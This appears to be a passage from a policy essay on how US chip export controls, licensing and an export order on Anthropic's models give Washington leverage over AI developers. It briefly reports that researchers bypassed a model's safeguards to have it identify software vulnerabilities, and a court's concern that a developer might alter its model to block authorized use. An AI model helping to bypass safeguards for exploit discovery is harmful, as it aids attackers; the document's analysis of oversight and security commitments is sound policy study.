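A company can lose bargaining power to a host government once it has invested in the country. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain that a multinational company starts out strong because it can invest in any of several countries, so the host government has to attract it. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it, and the government can demand higher taxes or even seize the mine. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had formed alliances inside and outside Chile, received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

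Vernon's theory predicts that every data center a developer finishes gives the host government more power over it, whether the site is in the United States or Abu Dhabi. A careful developer would allow for this before choosing a site. If it expects the Emirati government to extract 10 units later, it values the Gulf at only 75 today. L is then 25 without export controls, and closing the Gulf adds only 5.

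The evidence for Vernon's prediction is weaker outside mining and oil. According to Eden and colleagues, manufacturers mostly kept their bargaining power, especially in high technology, and a company can protect itself by continuing to supply new investment that the host wants. AI developers are well placed to do this because chips age so fast. A host that demanded too much from a developer could be left with outdated hardware. Investors also have more legal protection than they did in 1971, because international investment agreements now protect them from having to renegotiate (Sauvant and Wells, 2021, *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*).

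Washington's hold over existing American clusters weakens for the same reason. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, oil companies defeated it by moving their rigs out of the country, canceling new investments and getting help from the American government, even though their existing wells stayed in Canada. A developer could keep its Texas data center running and build the next one elsewhere, and within a few years the old site would matter much less. But the land and the grid connection remain useful after the chips are obsolete. A developer with a gigawatt of power in Texas would rather put new chips there than wait years for another connection, so the connection probably ties it to the site more firmly than the chips do.

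### Who needs to pass the chokepoint?

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states use global networks to coerce others, and chip controls are a good example. A state can gather information from a network's central points (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect) if it has legal authority over those points and domestic institutions capable of using it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both with the system banks use to send each other payment messages. With the internet, the United States could gather information but had no institution that could order companies to cut other countries off.

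Washington has what the theory requires for chips, because the foreign direct product rule gives it jurisdiction over factories in Taiwan, and BIS can demand reports or refuse licenses. Under the theory, Washington should therefore have a lot of power over buyers such as G42 and Humain, which cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. It should have much less power over an American developer, which may be kept from building at some sites abroad but can install the same chips in Texas without an export license.

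But Washington could put pressure on the developer through the host country. If it made chips for the Emirates conditional on Emirati security rules that match American ones, the developer would gain less by going there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions the Emirates as a large chip importer that does not yet regulate frontier AI effectively, and asks why countries that produce chips would supply a "compute haven" that undercuts their own regulation. That question is reasonable if regulation is their priority, but Washington had other priorities when it eased the export rules for the Emirates in July 2026.

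### Would either side carry out its threat?

Even with every foreign site closed, a developer could build a smaller cluster, or wait and lobby, instead of accepting a condition immediately. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Congress or a court will remove the condition within a year, and waiting costs 5 units. Waiting is then the better choice if the condition costs more than 20, because a one-in-four chance of avoiding a cost of 20 is worth 5. Washington's leverage, L, therefore cannot exceed 20, although it would be 30 if the developer had to decide at once. If the developer thinks the chance of removal is one in two, the limit falls to 10. That is less than the 15 Washington has with the Gulf open, so closing the Gulf would add nothing.

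A developer that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors, which should make it reluctant to wait. If they all wait, none falls behind the others, and the government has to worry about the whole industry's investment. Woll (2016), who also studied the bank rescues, concluded that finance had the most power when banks collectively did nothing and left the government to stabilize the economy.

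Washington would lose something too, since it wants the clusters built at home to bring in investment and help keep the American lead in AI. L is the most it could demand, and it may settle for far less if it is in a hurry. Closing the Gulf to the developer reassures Washington that the developer won't build there in the meantime, but it doesn't make Washington any more patient.

Refusing a license is also a weak threat if everyone knows that the government wants to grant it. An administration that wants the Gulf to run on American chips, and has promised them to the Gulf's rulers, would damage diplomatic relations by refusing. If the developer puts its chances of getting a license at 90 percent, the alternative is worth 83.5 and L is at most 16.5. Refusing one company while approving its competitors would do Washington less harm, because the Gulf would still get its chips. That threat is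 more believable, but it works only against companies that still need a license.

Letting developers build in the Gulf has another drawback for Washington, which the formula leaves out. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, quotes Vernon's concern that companies become "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence." A developer that ran a tenth of its compute in Abu Dhabi could probably ignore most Emirati requests. If it trained its best models there, it would have a strong interest in keeping the Emirati government happy, and might lobby Washington for that government. The same could happen with a site in France or Norway, so steering the developer from the Gulf to Europe would change which foreign government had this influence without removing it.

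## Has Washington used chip licenses to change what developers do?

There is no public record of a chip license that made an American developer change how it trains, tests or releases its models. Washington has used chip licensing to obtain security measures, investment and money, mostly from chip sellers, cloud companies and foreign governments. In June 2026 it did use export law to change a developer's conduct, but by requiring a license for the developer's models, not its chips.

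| Aim | What Washington obtained through chip licensing | Who has to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Cybersecurity and other conditions for Microsoft's Emirati data centers; unpublished security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain | The companies that receive the chips |
| Investment or money | A promise to fund matching data centers in the United States; a share of revenue from some chip sales to China | The Emirati government; NVIDIA and AMD |
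| Foreign policy | The prospect that G42 will become an American company | G42 |
| How developers train, test or release models | Nothing known from American developers | Nobody |

BIS keeps most licensing information confidential, so it could have issued a license with conditions on model testing or release without outsiders knowing. But a condition that delayed a well-known model would be hard to hide for long.

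The Diffusion Rule's limit on frontier training abroad would have come closest to using chip licenses to change what developers do, but BIS never enforced it. The limit also restricted only where a developer could train a model, not what the developer had to do before releasing it.

### How detailed a license can be

The Bureau of Industry and Security can ask a lot of companies that want to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires a seller of chips such as the H200 to limit its Chinese sales and to certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips.

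An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, although it may test a sample it chooses. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason," and exporters that use it then cannot get case-by-case review until they find another. The seller must also describe the Chinese site's physical security and give BIS the site's procedures for screening customers.

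Under one term, if the Chinese buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s, since anybody could then download them. BIS may have had military users in mind rather than open releases, but the text makes no exception for publication. Of the published chip rules now in force, this term comes closest to a condition on releasing models, and it applies to developers in China.

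NVIDIA makes these promises, but it has little control over what a customer of a Chinese cloud company does with a finished model. BIS says it will check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate." BIS presumably has the most leverage over NVIDIA, which will want more licenses.

BIS could write a similar term into a license for an American developer's cluster in Saudi Arabia. For example, it could bar the developer from releasing a model trained on the chips until government evaluators have tested it. Such a condition would be easy to draft, but the developer could turn down the license and build in Texas instead. That would make it harder to get the condition accepted than in China, where buyers had faced a presumption of denial and could not get comparable chips elsewhere.

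### A share of NVIDIA's revenue

The administration has also asked chip sellers for money. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China, in return for licenses. Trump confirmed the deal publicly. Later that month, NVIDIA told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. When Trump announced in December that NVIDIA could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, he raised the government's share to 25 percent.

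The legal basis for the first deal was doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives BIS most of its powers, bars fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A payment made to get a license looks a lot like a fee, though the companies could have called it voluntary.

The day before the January 2026 rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, under a law on imports that threaten national security. The tariff takes the place of a payment term, which the rule doesn't contain. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Chips bound for China therefore have to enter the country first, and the government can charge the tariff when they do.

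The chips have to make this detour because BIS requires testing in American laboratories. A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably measure an H200 just as well, so BIS may have chosen American ones partly to make the tariff possible, though its stated reason is the need for accurate specifications. An import tariff at least avoids the wording of both prohibitions, but a court might still ask whether a charge on goods that enter only to leave again is really a tax on exports.

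These payments show that the administration is willing to attach demands that have little to do with security to chip sales. But it asked for a share of a sale, which is easy to measure and costs American developers nothing. If it asked a developer to change its testing, officials would have to decide what testing is adequate.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Washington put direct pressure on a developer in early 2026 through military purchasing rather than chip controls. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

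Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the later court opinion and dates the dispute to January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

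The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, concluding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

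The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It does not stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else, or the same contractors from using Claude in their other work. The Pentagon could take away only its own business, which Anthropic was prepared to lose, and there is no sign that the company has dropped its two prohibitions.

### A license for models instead of chips

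The Commerce Department can also use export controls to restrict a developer's models. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners working on cyberdefense. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

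This was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it needs a license, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but had never issued one this broad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

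The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that much weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic obviously wanted to play the problem down, but anyone with access to the Amazon report could test that claim.

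On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

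Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards to test before a broad release. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks (techniques that bypass the safeguards) and set aside staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

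No chip license is known to contain conditions like these. It is unclear how many of them were new, because Anthropic says they reflect both existing work and new proposals, and government partners had been testing its models before release for nearly two years. The clearest change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary users.

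The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) concludes that the conditions "read as the price of getting back online." That seems right, though Washington was under pressure too. Rozenshtein noted early on that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and The Next Web reports that several outlets attributed the reversal partly to fears that foreign rivals would catch up.

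This order covered foreign users wherever the servers were, so building abroad would not have protected Anthropic from it. The company would have had to cut off foreign users served from a data center in Abu Dhabi, just as it did those served from one in Indiana.

OpenAI also changed a release that month, limiting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal." There is no report that the government ordered OpenAI to do this or threatened to. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models offline, which may have made the request more persuasive.

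### Why is Anthropic not on the Emirati list?

On July 10, ten days after the department lifted the model controls, eight American companies gained license-free access to chips in the Emirates. Anthropic was not among them. BIS did not explain in the Federal Register text how it chose the eight. No public record shows that Anthropic applied to be included, that BIS refused it, or that the company planned its own site in the country.

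No published evidence connects the list to either dispute, although the timing invites suspicion, especially since Hegseth had publicly celebrated the June order. The list may simply build on the examples of approved operators for the Emirates that Lutnick gave in May 2025, since it includes all six companies he named. Anthropic was missing from those examples months before it fell out with the Pentagon. The list also omits CoreWeave, an American company that owns large AI clusters.

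Anthropic may not have wanted a place. In a staff memo that Wired reported in July 2025, Amodei wrote that the company had pushed against large data centers in the Middle East, although he was by then open to Gulf investment. Anthropic also uses other companies' data centers, such as Amazon's site in Indiana, so it has less need for its own permission to import chips.

If Anthropic wanted Emirati compute, it could probably rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or another listed company. This is uncertain because the final recipient "and all end users" must be on the list. BIS has not said whether a cloud customer is an end user for this purpose, and its language is inconsistent. In its January rule on China, BIS calls cloud customers "remote end users," which suggests they are a kind of end user, but it also lists them separately from the end users who receive the hardware.

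The better reading is that tenants do not have to be on the list. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all rent computing capacity to other companies. If every tenant had to be listed, none of the four could use its exemption for an ordinary cloud data center, and the exemption would give them very little. BIS has also long held that remote use is not an export. The June letter supported the stricter reading by treating access to a model as an export, but it applied to Anthropic's models and the department has withdrawn it.

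Who owns the servers matters more as the tenant's role grows. If Amazon owned a cluster in Abu Dhabi and Anthropic used all of it over the internet, Anthropic would still receive no hardware. If Anthropic bought the servers and only rented space in Amazon's building, it would be the end user and the shipment would need a license. A cloud company planning a site for a single unlisted developer would do well to ask BIS for an advisory opinion first.

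Anthropic can also ask to join the list, and the rule does not limit what the Commerce Secretary may ask for in return. The Commerce Department could then raise a developer's testing or security practices without writing them into a regulation.

### What could a license legally demand?

BIS can require licenses and take other steps necessary to carry out ECRA, unless the law prohibits them. The act's main purposes, national security and foreign policy, are broad enough to cover most conditions on what happens to chips abroad.

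Suppose an American developer applies to put a large cluster in Saudi Arabia. BIS would find some conditions much easier to defend than others:

- **Protect the weights of any model trained on the chips.** This would be easy to defend, because theft abroad is a direct risk of the export and BIS already restricts transfers of such weights in the China rule.
- **Let the government test any model trained on the chips before release.** BIS could argue that a dangerous model trained abroad might help a foreign military or criminal hackers. The condition would be new, but it would still concern the exported chips.
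- **Let the government test every model the developer releases, including those it trains in Texas.** This would be hard to defend, because those models have no connection with the shipment. Congress has not given BIS a general power to supervise AI development inside the United States.

The China rule is weak support for a testing rule for Texas. BIS might answer that the China rule already affects the domestic economy, since its supply terms protect American chip buyers from delays. BIS justified those terms by the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and a future administration could say that safe models at home serve national security too. But the supply terms limit the export's own effects on the United States, while a testing rule would use the export to regulate something else.

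A court might never settle the question. Section 1762 of ECRA, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on to issue rules without notice or public comment, also exempts the bureau's actions from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but it would have trouble winning by arguing that a license condition was merely unwise or disproportionate. Applicants that will need more licenses from BIS are also unlikely to sue.

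The June order had a weaker legal basis than a chip license would have. Shipping a server to Riyadh is an export, but it is far from clear that letting someone there query a model in Indiana is one too. Mayer Brown points out that the order conflicts with BIS's long-standing view of remote access. The House's bill on remote access also suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the authority to control it.

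Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the other half of the order, which covered foreigners inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released." A user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers. But under BIS's existing rules, sharing the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as a release just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat distillation differently.

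Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible. The export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify. If so, the government could justify blocking dangerous answers. It could justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from harmless ones, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could. The essay in Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

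The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

BIS could have taken the more conventional step of adding advanced models to its list of controlled items. Instead, in November, it deleted the existing entry for model weights. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could still use a temporary category for technologies it has not yet classified, and set technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. BIS therefore has one legally sound tool, which covers only clusters abroad, and a second that covers a developer's foreign customers everywhere but that a court might strike down.

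### Would this administration want to?

The new chip rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, sets no conditions on how American companies train or release models. The same day, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

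Officials have mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2 executive order created a framework for developers to offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Ten days later, the department sent Anthropic its letter. Just Security called the order a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach, and warned that a government unwilling to write general safety rules may have to issue private, one-off directives.

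Such directives suit an administration that opposes regulation because they let it act against one company without committing to a standard for the others. They also make favoritism hard to rule out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic asked afterwards for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

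It is also unclear which officials would decide on a safety condition for chip licenses. BIS issues the licenses, but when it announced the November rule, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A proposal to make a developer's Saudi license depend on model testing would probably need support from the White House, which has spent two years promising the Gulf easier access to American chips.
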